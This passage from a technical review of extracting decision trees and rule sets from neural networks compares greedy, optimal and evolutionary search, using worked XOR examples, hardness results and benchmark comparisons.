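The comparison with column generation on the true labels avoids this problem. Switching to the network's labels raised fidelity by 14.4 points on XOR, 4.7 on MAGIC and FICO, 1.6 on MB-ER and 0.6 on MB-HIST. Also using the hidden layers added between 0 and 1.3 points. Hemker and colleagues recommend using them for harder tasks because they helped most on FICO, where the network was least accurate. For most purposes, the simpler pedagogical version without the hidden layers seems sufficient.

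CGXplain returned exactly the same rules when rerun on the same network and data with different random seeds, while ECLAIRE's rules changed. This repeatability does not extend to retraining. Across the five splits, each with a newly trained network, the standard deviation of the rule count was 0.8 to 2.0 for CGX-dec and 12 to 74 for ECLAIRE. Relative to the average rule count, though, CGX-dec varied more than ECLAIRE on XOR (50% against 19%) and FICO (25% against 8%).

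Hemker and colleagues report no lower bounds, so it is unclear how close their rule sets are to the best possible ones of the same size. On XOR, two rules with four conditions in total define the true class, but CGXplain used 10.4 conditions.

### Branch and bound for decision trees

Solvers for optimal sparse decision trees usually minimise the number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf, the objective that *ArborEnum* (2026) also uses. For extraction the errors are disagreements with the network:

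score = disagreements + p × leaves

Branch and bound looks for the tree with the lowest score without examining every tree. Suppose the penalty p is 1.5 per leaf for the five-input network, and the search has already found a tree that tests x1 and then x2. This tree has three leaves and disagrees with the network on 4 of the 32 inputs, so it scores 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. Any tree with six or more leaves scores at least 9 from the leaf penalty alone, so the search can discard all of them.

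The search next considers partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others can still be split. If a tree tests x1 at the root and turns the "yes" branch into a leaf, it has 8 disagreements in that branch and at least two leaves. Its score can't fall below 11, so the search also discards every way of completing the other branch.

A solver can optimise the two branches of a test separately, because a choice in one has no effect on the other. With x4 at the root, each branch holds 16 inputs, 4 of them in class 1. The lowest-scoring subtree for either branch is a single leaf, with a score of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. The best tree with x4 at the root therefore scores 11, and the solver can skip all other trees with that root. Solvers also store the results for each group of inputs, since testing x1 and then x2 produces the same groups as testing x2 and then x1.

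In the end no tree scores below 8.5. Unlike greedy search, this method has checked or excluded every alternative to its first test.

### Labels from a network

Ordinary data can contain two people with identical features and different outcomes. No tree can classify both correctly, so a solver can add these unavoidable errors to its lower bound and discard more trees. When a tree is fitted to a network's predictions instead, identical inputs always have the same label, so the bound no longer includes such errors unless the solver uses too few thresholds to separate some inputs that the network labels differently.

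The number of queries matters more. A certificate applies only to the sampled inputs, and on a small sample the winning tree may score highest by luck. Suppose the solver chooses among trees with three tests, drawn from 1,000 fixed in advance, and four leaves. That gives 1,000³ × 2⁴ = 16 billion trees. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, there is a 95% probability that every tree's measured fidelity is within √(ln(2M/0.05)/(2n)) of its true value, where M is the number of trees and n the number of independent queries.

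With 1,000 queries, this margin is 11.7 percentage points, and the certified tree could be 23 points worse than the best one. With 100,000 queries, the margin is 1.2 points, and the tree could be 2.3 points worse. The guarantee then covers the whole distribution the queries came from, although this distribution may differ from real inputs. More queries also slow the optimisation, particularly if each new value of a continuous feature adds another threshold.

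### What the certificate covers

An optimality certificate shows that a tree is the best one for the given inputs, thresholds and penalty, and changing any of these can change which tree is best. If a network switches its decision at age 47 and the solver only considers thresholds of 40 and 50, even the best tree will get the network's decision wrong for some people between those ages. In the five-input example, the exact tree with seven leaves is best when the penalty p is below 1, a tree with three leaves when p is between 1 and 2, and the constant answer when p is above 2.

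Several trees can also tie for the best score. At p = 1.5, trees that test x1 with x2, x3 or x5 all score 8.5, and each pair can come in either order, so six trees tie. A reader who sees only a tree with x2 might conclude that the network relies on x2 and ignores x3 and x5. ArborEnum addresses this by listing the Rashomon set, the trees whose scores are within a chosen distance of the best. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an arbitrary choice of the solver.

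### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

Continuous features are the main difficulty for tree solvers. A feature can have almost as many useful thresholds as there are inputs, so ten features and 1,000 inputs give about 10,000 possible tests. A full tree of depth two has three tests, which can be chosen in about 10¹² ways. A tree of depth three has seven tests and about 10²⁸ combinations, and one of depth four has 15 tests and about 10⁶⁰ combinations. An extra level therefore enlarges the search far more than a few extra features do.

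Older solvers often avoided this by first reducing each feature to a few thresholds. *ArborEnum* describes two methods that work directly on the continuous values. One, from 2022, computes bounds for whole ranges of thresholds and discards those that cannot contain an optimal tree. The other, by Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), uses looser bounds that take less time to compute.

*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses the fact that a small change in a threshold can change the loss only a little. If moving a threshold sends ten inputs to the other branch, the lowest possible number of errors can fall by at most ten. Suppose the best tree that uses a particular threshold makes 50 errors, and the search has already found a tree that makes 30. Moving the threshold past up to 20 inputs in either direction cannot improve on 30,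 so evaluating one threshold eliminates about 40 others. The method is still approximate for deep trees.

Other recent work also gives up proof of optimality for speed. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) covers solvers that can stop at any point and return the best tree found so far, and ArborEnum has approximate versions that replace part of the search with a fast heuristic. In *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025) point out that exact tree algorithms make trees more useful as approximations of black-box models. They divided a map into zones with similar predictions. Solving this problem exactly took too long as the number of locations grew, so they merged nearby points first and proved a limit on the resulting error.

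Regression trees, which predict numbers, could imitate a network's output probabilities instead of its classes. *RS-ORT* (2025) finds optimal regression trees on continuous features with a search that branches only on the variables that describe the tree's structure. The paper reports that a 2023 method handles 2 million examples, but that method looks for sparse trees. Whether a solver finishes depends at least as much on tree depth and the number of thresholds as on the number of examples.

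### Born-again trees

In 2020 Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed how to convert a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, into a single decision tree of minimal size that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every input. They called this a born-again tree.

Suppose three one-test trees vote on whether a patient is at risk. The first tests whether age is above 50, the second whether age is above 60, and the third whether cholesterol is above 200. These thresholds divide patients into six cells, three age groups by two cholesterol levels. The vote is the same for every patient in a cell, so the problem is finite even though age and cholesterol are continuous.

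The method works on boxes of neighbouring cells. A box in which every cell has the same class needs no test. For any other box, the smallest depth is

depth(box) = 1 + the minimum over all thresholds of max(depth(one side), depth(other side))

Dynamic programming solves each box once and reuses the result. Patients with high cholesterol are at risk above age 50 and the others above age 60, so testing cholesterol first gives a tree of depth two, while testing age first gives depth three. To minimise the number of leaves instead of the depth, the algorithm adds the leaf counts of the two branches rather than taking the maximum of their depths.

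The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten thresholds per feature, each feature has 66 possible ranges, so five features give about 1.25 billion boxes and ten give 1.6 × 10¹⁸. The algorithm uses bounds to skip many of these. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that Vidal and Schiffer also proved that the problem is NP-hard and that the smallest depth never exceeds the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees. For larger cases, they offer a heuristic that keeps exact fidelity but not minimal size.

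They also observed that many regions of a born-again tree contribute little to classifying real cases, because the tree must match the original ensemble's prediction on every possible input.

Neural networks generally have no such grid, because their boundaries on continuous features can be diagonal. If all the features are categorical, as in NN2Rules, the same dynamic programming would work in principle, with each combination of values as a cell.

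### What the hardness results rule out

Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, showed that no algorithm can find an optimal tree in polynomial time for every data set unless P = NP. The trees had to fit the data set perfectly, and their tests could be more general than the value of one feature. The result left open whether the task would be easier if queries or some errors were allowed.

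Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that a problem very close to rule extraction is NP-hard, even when the algorithm can query the function and the tree it finds may make some errors. The function is one that a tree with s leaves computes exactly. The algorithm can query it as often as its running time allows, and also receives random inputs from some distribution. It must find a tree with at most s leaves that agrees with the function on all but a small constant share of inputs from that distribution.

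The proof encodes another hard problem, finding a small vertex cover, which is a set of points in a graph that touches every line between points. For each graph, the proof defines a function with one true-or-false feature per point. The function equals 1 when exactly two features are true and a line joins their points. If the graph has m lines and its smallest vertex cover has k points, any tree for this function needs at least k + m leaves, while a small cover allows a smaller tree. A modified function ties tree size to cover size closely enough that an algorithm for finding small trees would also find small covers.

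The result holds even if the algorithm receives a complete description of the function. Access to a network's weights therefore does not solve the problem in general, so this problem affects both decompositional and pedagogical methods.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may have 100 times as many leaves as necessary, or any other constant multiple, although the permitted share of errors depends on the multiple. A method from 1989 is much faster than the exact algorithms, but its trees can be larger than the smallest one by more than any fixed power of the number of features.

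These results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a particular network is hard to describe. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that general solvers for integer programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

The distribution of inputs also matters. If all combinations of true-or-false features are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm that uses queries finds small, accurate trees in almost polynomial time. Uniform queries therefore make optimisation easier but, as with TREPAN, they can lower fidelity on real inputs.

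## Whether global search avoids the errors of greedy search

Evolutionary search and optimal solvers need far more computation than a greedy tree learner. The extra computation is worthwhile if greedy search makes errors that a search over whole trees or rule sets would avoid. These errors are easiest to see when two features matter only in combination.

### Greedy search on XOR

Suppose a network computes a XOR b, so it outputs class 1 when exactly one of the true-or-false features a and b is true. The four combinations of a and b are equally common in the data. A third feature, c, has no effect on the network's output but matches it 60% of the time for each combination of a and b.

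Knowing a alone leaves both classes equally likely, and so does knowing b alone, so both features have an information gain of 0. Feature c gains 1 − h(0.6), or about 0.03 bits, so a greedy learner puts it at the root. In each branch, a and b still gain nothing by themselves. A learner that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure therefore tests a and b twice over, once for each value of c, and ends with 7 internal nodes. Three are enough:

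```
a?
  yes -> b?   yes -> 0,  no -> 1
  no  -> b?   yes -> 1,  no -> 0
```

The greedy tree grows by always splitting the leaf with the most disagreements. The table compares its fidelity at each size with the best fidelity that any tree of that size can reach.

| Internal nodes | Greedy tree | Best possible tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 100% |
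| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 90% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

A learner that stops when no test gives any gain would stop after the first node. Its tree would contain only c, the one feature that the network does not use.

An m-of-n test could help, because 2-of-{a, b} gains about 0.31 bits, ten times as much as c. TREPAN's hill climbing cannot find this test. It starts from c, the best single feature, and can only add conditions. Adding a or b, negated or not, lowers the gain to about 0.01 bits, so the search stops at c. The beam search in Craven's thesis keeps two candidates, but c and NOT c would fill both places.

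Queries remove part of the problem. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so in its queries c agrees with the answer only half the time. All three features then have a true gain of 0, and chance decides which one looks best, apart from a slight advantage for c from the original training examples. On queries alone, a or b ends up at the root two times out of three, and the tree then needs only 3 internal nodes. This becomes less likely with more irrelevant features. With eight of them, the number in ECLAIRE's XOR task, an irrelevant feature ends up at the root eight times out of ten, and the same random choice repeats in every branch. If all the features are true-or-false, the finished tree has 89 internal nodes on average.

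A learner could also look one step ahead and score each test together with the best test that could follow it. This solves XOR, because testing a and then b gains a full bit of information. It fails on the parity of three features, where the class is 1 when an odd number of them are true, because any two of them give no information about the class. Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, found that greedy trees were as accurate as trees built with lookahead, and that lookahead could produce larger and less accurate trees. Functions like XOR may therefore be uncommon in ordinary data, although looking one step ahead is much more limited than searching over whole trees.

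### Repeated subtrees and unstable splits

The greedy XOR tree tests c first, and both branches then lead to the same three-node subtree. A reader might wrongly conclude from this order that c matters. Global search avoids the repetition by leaving c out.

Other repetitions come from the tree format, and no search can remove them. Suppose a network gives class 1 when a AND b holds or when d AND e holds. Two rules with four conditions in total describe it. A tree that tests a first has to test d AND e both when a is false and when a is true but b is false. It has 6 internal nodes, and no tree for this network has fewer. With a third pair of features, the rules have six conditions and the smallest tree has 14 internal nodes. An optimal tree can therefore still make the network look more complicated than the rules do.

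The choice of split can also change with the sample. Suppose that at some node test A matches the network on 80% of inputs and test B on 79%, with only A matching on 11% and only B matching on 10%. In a sample of 1,000 queries, B scores higher about one time in four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes about 5,700 queries, and if the two tests tie exactly, no number of queries is enough. Near-ties may explain why a third of the nodes still had different tests when Bastani and colleagues repeated an extraction with 20,000 queries per node. In a greedy tree, a different test near the root changes which inputs reach every node below it. Global search can also give different results for different samples, because the best tree for one sample may not be the best for the next.

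CART tries every threshold of every feature, so a feature with hundreds of distinct values has hundreds of chances to score well by luck, while a true-or-false feature has one. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that this can also bias CART towards features with many possible thresholds. They fitted several methods to the predictions of random forests, including CTree, which reduces the bias by using a statistical test to choose the feature before it looks for a threshold. On XOR, though, CTree would still choose c, because neither a nor b is associated with the answer by itself.

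### Global search on XOR

An optimal solver can handle three features because it compares whole trees. It selects the tree with 3 internal nodes no matter how small the gain from its root split is.

Incomplete rule sets can also guide a search over rule sets. The rule IF a AND NOT b THEN 1, with class 0 as the default, matches the network on 75% of inputs, and adding IF b AND NOT a THEN 1 raises fidelity to 100%. But the search has to find both conditions of a rule together, because a rule with only one condition on a or b has 50% fidelity. That is no better than a constant answer and worse than IF c THEN 1, which has 60%.

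To be correct, a rule must fix all k features in the parity, so it covers only 1 in 2ᵏ inputs and raises fidelity above 50% by that share. This gain halves with each feature added to the parity. Rules that fix only some of these features do not raise fidelity. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random rule of the right length is correct when there are 20 features in all.

| Features in the parity | Fidelity with one correct rule | Rules for 100% fidelity | Chance of a random correct rule |
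|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 1 in 380 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 4 | 1 in 2,280 |
| 4 | 56.3% | 8 | 1 in 9,690 |
| 8 | 50.4% | 128 | 1 in 251,940 |

The last row corresponds to the function in Zilke's hand-built network, with 12 irrelevant inputs added. An evolutionary search would have little to guide it on this function. Even if it found a correct rule, the constant answer would score highest at G-REX's usual penalty of 0.2 points per condition, because the rule's eight conditions add a penalty of 1.6 points and raise fidelity by only 0.4. Global search therefore handles a few interacting features well, but it cannot find a short rule set for a function that does not have one.

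### Greedy and optimal trees on the same data

Comparing whole methods, such as G-REX and C5.0, does not isolate the effect of the search, because the methods also differ in the rules they can express. Studies of decision trees come closest to a fair test, since greedy and optimal learners can choose from the same splits. However, the learners in these studies learn from labelled data rather than from a network.

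Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Decision Tree Induction*, ran C4.5 and CART on thousands of synthetic data sets and compared the results with the optimal trees. According to a summary by van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, the greedy trees were about one standard deviation larger than the true ones. The average path from root to leaf, weighted by the number of cases, was very close to optimal, but the longest path was about twice as long as necessary. The extra size would therefore matter mainly to someone reading the whole tree to understand the model, since it adds very little to the average number of steps needed to classify a case.

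Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 109 real data sets with two classes and between 250 and 100,000 examples. They built greedy trees with CART and optimal trees with a solver called STreeD. They divided each numerical feature at ten quantiles and gave both methods the same yes/no tests. They chose the size of each tree by cross-validation.

At the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on test data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. All three differences were statistically significant. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. The optimal trees also had a lower average error across all sizes from 1 to 16 leaves.

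This dependence on the depth limit explains why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers who proposed optimal solvers usually limited CART to the same depth and found that their trees were better. Others let CART grow freely and found that CART's trees were better. One 2021 comparison let greedy trees reach depth 30 but set an optimal solver's penalty so high that its trees averaged at most 3.4 leaves on any data set.

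An optimal search produces small trees only if the objective rewards them. In a 2007 study that van der Linden and colleagues describe, an optimal learner had to put a minimum number of examples in each leaf but had no limit on depth. On 9 of 20 data sets, it was significantly more accurate than a version of C4.5 under the same restriction, and on one it was less accurate, but its trees were 1.5 times as large.

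#### The score that each search can use

Part of global search's advantage comes from the choice of score. In Craven's five-input network, the best tree that tests only x1 matches the network on 75% of inputs, the same as always answering class 0. A greedy learner that scored splits by fidelity would therefore find no improvement from splitting on x1, although x1 belongs at the root. The split does have positive information gain, which is why greedy learners need a score of that kind.

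A solver can minimise errors directly, so it does not need a substitute such as entropy or Gini impurity. When van der Linden and colleagues had a solver minimise either substitute over the whole tree, it did significantly worse on test data than when it minimised errors. CART, by contrast, did better with entropy or Gini impurity than with errors. For rule extraction, this suggests that a solver should minimise disagreements with the network rather than use information gain, which suits greedy methods better.

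#### More data does not repair the splits

On synthetic data from known trees of depth three, with more than 1,000 training examples and no noise, CART and the optimal trees both reached 100% accuracy. CART needed 11 leaves, while the optimal trees needed 8, the true number. When CART had a depth limit, its accuracy levelled off at 98%, and it could not recover the true tree even with a limit of four, one level deeper than that tree. Adding irrelevant features made CART use more false splits and more leaves but did not affect the optimal trees. CART's errors here are the same as in the XOR example, though milder.

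The same thing happened on three large real data sets. Beyond a certain amount of data, the depth-limited greedy learner chose the same features and thresholds however many examples were added. CART without a depth limit kept improving, but it did so by growing larger trees. On Electricity, one of the three data sets, the optimal tree and CART's tree had similar accuracy with 10,000 training examples, but the optimal tree had 8 leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

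The noise-free experiment resembles extraction, where labels are unlimited and consistent, yet even with the extra data the greedy tree was larger than the optimal one. But the target in that experiment was a small tree, and a network's decision boundary usually does not have that form. Van der Linden and colleagues also used targets with a straight boundary that depended on several features at once. On these targets, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees but much larger, while at equal depth the optimal trees were more accurate. If no small tree fits the network well, the choice of tree size matters more than the choice between greedy and optimal search.

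### Greedy, optimal and evolved trees

Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten (2026) compared all three kinds of search in *Evolving Features vs Evolving Entire Trees with GP for Interpretable Survival Analysis*. Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as relapse or death, and each leaf of a survival tree holds a survival curve for one group of patients. They also built their trees from data rather than from a network.

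Their first experiment is a continuous version of the XOR problem. Simulated patients belong to one of two survival distributions, depending on whether exactly one of two conditions holds:

- f0 ≤ 0.6, where f0 = x0² + x1²
- f1 ≤ 0, where f1 = x0·x1

The table gives the prediction error of the greedy tree, averaged over ten splits of the data. The error of the true tree is 0.074.

| Features available to the greedy learner | Error |
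|---|---|
| x0 and x1 | 0.106 |
| f0 and f1 as numbers | 0.096 |
| x0, x1 and the two correct conditions | 0.083 |
| Only the two correct conditions | 0.074 |

The third row shows the greedy error most clearly. The greedy learner had both of the conditions it needed, but it split on x0 or x1 instead because those splits could score better at the root. Once Schlender and colleagues removed x0 and x1, the learner found the true tree every time. The optimal and evolved trees always reached 0.074, using conditions that genetic programming built from x0 and x1. The greedy learner also reached 0.074 when genetic programming supplied complete yes/no conditions, but only 0.092 when genetic programming supplied numerical features and the learner chose the thresholds.

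The advantage of global search mostly disappeared on data from real patients. The next table shows scores for trees of depth three on two breast cancer data sets, GBSG and METABRIC. The score is the share of patient pairs that the tree ranks correctly by survival, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Search and features | GBSG | METABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, original features | 0.643 | 0.606 |
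| Optimal, original features | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Greedy, evolved numerical features | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| Optimal, evolved yes/no conditions | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| Evolved tree and conditions | 0.676 | 0.661 |

With the original features, changing the type of search changed the score by at most 0.014. Giving the greedy learner better features raised its score by 0.041 on GBSG and 0.051 on METABRIC. The last three rows each report the best model found, which favours them over the single trees in the first two. Schlender and colleagues also point out that the greedy learner had an advantage in those rows because it chose the thresholds itself, so its evolved features could use their full length for a formula. The other two methods had to fit the threshold into the same space. The test sets had only 696 and 381 patients, so differences of about 0.01 are weak evidence for any of the methods.

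Evolving whole trees was much faster in this setting. On one processor core, the first generation took 45 minutes for evolved trees, 2.1 hours for optimal trees with evolved conditions, and 19 hours for greedy trees with evolved numerical features. The greedy and optimal versions have to build a new tree for each candidate set of features, while an evolved tree can be scored immediately. A greedy learner is fast when it runs once, but it can lose this advantage when it runs repeatedly inside another search.

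### How close greedy trees come to the optimum

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) are more sceptical of global search. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, they argue that greedy trees are often optimal or nearly optimal in cases where the optimum can be computed, so it will be hard to beat them consistently with better search. For the first claim, they cite a 2019 paper on optimal sparse trees by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer rather than testing it themselves.

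Their benchmark on 42 data sets seems to support them. CART averaged 73.5 on a score that weights all classes equally, compared with 68.6 for Classy, which selects rule lists by description length, and 65.9 for CORELS, which proves that its rule lists are optimal. However, a rule list cannot express the same functions as a tree of similar size, so the difference may come from the form of the rules rather than the search. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, also found that modern rule learners struggled to compete with CART, but it has the same limitation.

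Another comparison in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's benchmark does keep the form of the model fixed. GradTree trains an ordinary single-feature decision tree by gradient descent, adjusting all its splits together. Its developer presents this as a way to escape the limits of choosing one split at a time (Marton, 2026, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*). GradTree averaged 62.2 in the benchmark, more than 11 points below CART, though Marton reports much better results in his own experiments. The benchmark still shows that adjusting a whole tree at once does not guarantee a better tree than greedy search, because gradient descent can also settle on a poor solution.

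The sceptical view is compatible with van der Linden and colleagues' results if "close to optimal" refers to accuracy. A gap of 1.3 to 1.7 points at equal depth is small for someone who only wants predictions, but trees with such similar accuracy can still differ greatly in structure. In the XOR example, the greedy tree and the optimal tree both reach 100% fidelity, but the greedy tree has 7 internal nodes and begins with a feature that the network ignores, so a reader who wants to know what the network does needs the optimal tree.

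### Oversearching

A longer search can also make the result worse. It may try so many candidates that one fits the sample well by chance, and then select that one over a candidate that would do better on new inputs. *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) examined this problem, called oversearching, in ordinary learning.

The effect is easy to calculate for candidates that match the network only by chance. The table shows roughly how high the best candidate scores on average, assuming that each has a true fidelity of 50% and that their scores are independent.

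| Candidates tried | Best score on 200 inputs | Best score on 20,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.6% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 61.5% | 51.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 67.2% | 51.7% |

On 200 inputs, the best of 1,000 useless candidates usually scores higher than a candidate with a true fidelity of 60%. A search that tries only 20 candidates is much less likely to choose a useless one over the better one, so greedy search has some protection from this error because it tries fewer candidates.

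Other work from the 1990s suggested something similar. Thomas Dietterich argued in 1995 that optimal trees were prone to overfitting, as van der Linden and colleagues note. *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules* (Webb, 1996) compared a greedy rule learner with a system that learned and used every possible rule, and found that the greedy learner predicted better. This result is less relevant to rule extraction, because a system that keeps every rule does not search for a small rule set.

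Limiting the size of the tree seems to prevent most of the overfitting. In van der Linden and colleagues' experiments on large data sets, optimal trees of depth three overfitted small training samples and were less accurate than greedy trees of the same depth. When cross-validation could choose a smaller tree, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate. This tuning made less difference as the training set grew.

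Rule extraction can also use more queries to reduce the chance that a candidate scores well by luck, since the network can label 20,000 as easily as 200. An evolutionary search could draw new queries in each generation, so that no candidate benefits from the same sample for long. Scores would then fluctuate between generations, and the search would have to rescore its best candidates before comparing them with new ones.

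Fresh queries do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. A thorough search will find rules that fit unrealistic inputs, and it may use up its limited number of conditions on them, as TREPAN did with impossible telephone faults. Checking the candidates on real inputs would reveal this, but real inputs are often scarce. If an analyst uses 200 real inputs to choose among 1,000 candidates, the second row of the table applies again. It is safer to search on queries, reduce the candidates to a handful on the Pareto front, choose among those on some of the real inputs, and measure fidelity on the remaining real inputs.

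### Different runs and tied rule sets

A randomized global search can return a different rule set each time it runs. Suppose an evolutionary search for a XOR b among 20 features starts with 100 random candidates, each with one rule of two conditions for class 1. About one run in four starts with a correct rule. If the target is the parity of three features and each rule has three conditions, about one run in 23 does. The other runs depend on mutation and crossover to find one.

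A population can converge early, which may leave the search little time to find a better rule. With tournaments of two and no mutation or crossover, copies of the best candidate fill almost all of a population of 100 within about nine generations. If the population contains no correct rule, that candidate might be IF c THEN 1, with 60% fidelity. Adding a condition on only a or only b lowers its fidelity to 55%, while adding the right conditions on both raises it to 65%. The population then gets stuck at IF c THEN 1 for the same reason TREPAN's hill climbing does, unless a mutation changes two conditions at once or a worse candidate survives long enough to improve.

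Schlender and colleagues took precautions against both problems. They ran each search 30 times on different splits of the data. They also found that many random trees in a starting population divided the patients into the same groups and so had the same score. Their method therefore replaced duplicates with new random trees, up to a set number of attempts. With that limit, somewhat more than half of the starting trees grouped the patients uniquely.

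Runs with similar scores may have found different rules. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found in their benchmark that the average score of one rule learner, RRL, varied by only about 0.3 points across three random seeds, but they did not measure whether the rules stayed the same.

Exact solvers avoid random variation, but when several trees share the best score, the order of the search can decide which one a solver returns. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) compares solvers mainly on speed because all optimal methods find the same solutions, which is true of the score but not necessarily of the tree.

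For XOR, each of these rule sets has two conditions and 75% fidelity:

- IF a AND NOT b THEN 1; default 0
- IF b AND NOT a THEN 1; default 0
- IF a AND b THEN 0; default 1
- IF NOT a AND NOT b THEN 0; default 1

Each is wrong on a different quarter of the inputs, so any two of them disagree on half. A reader might infer from the first that b counts against class 1 and from the second that it counts in favour. High fidelity limits this disagreement, because two rule sets with fidelity F can disagree on at most 2(1 − F) of the inputs. With two classes and 95% fidelity, that is 10%.

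Rule sets with equal scores can explain the network differently. In the earlier example of two symptoms that always occur together, a rule about either one matched the network on every real patient. An analyst can look for such ties by running the search with several seeds and several samples of queries, then listing the conditions that appear in every high-scoring result. If the results use different features, the analyst can query the network while changing one of those features and holding the others fixed, to see which ones it responds to.
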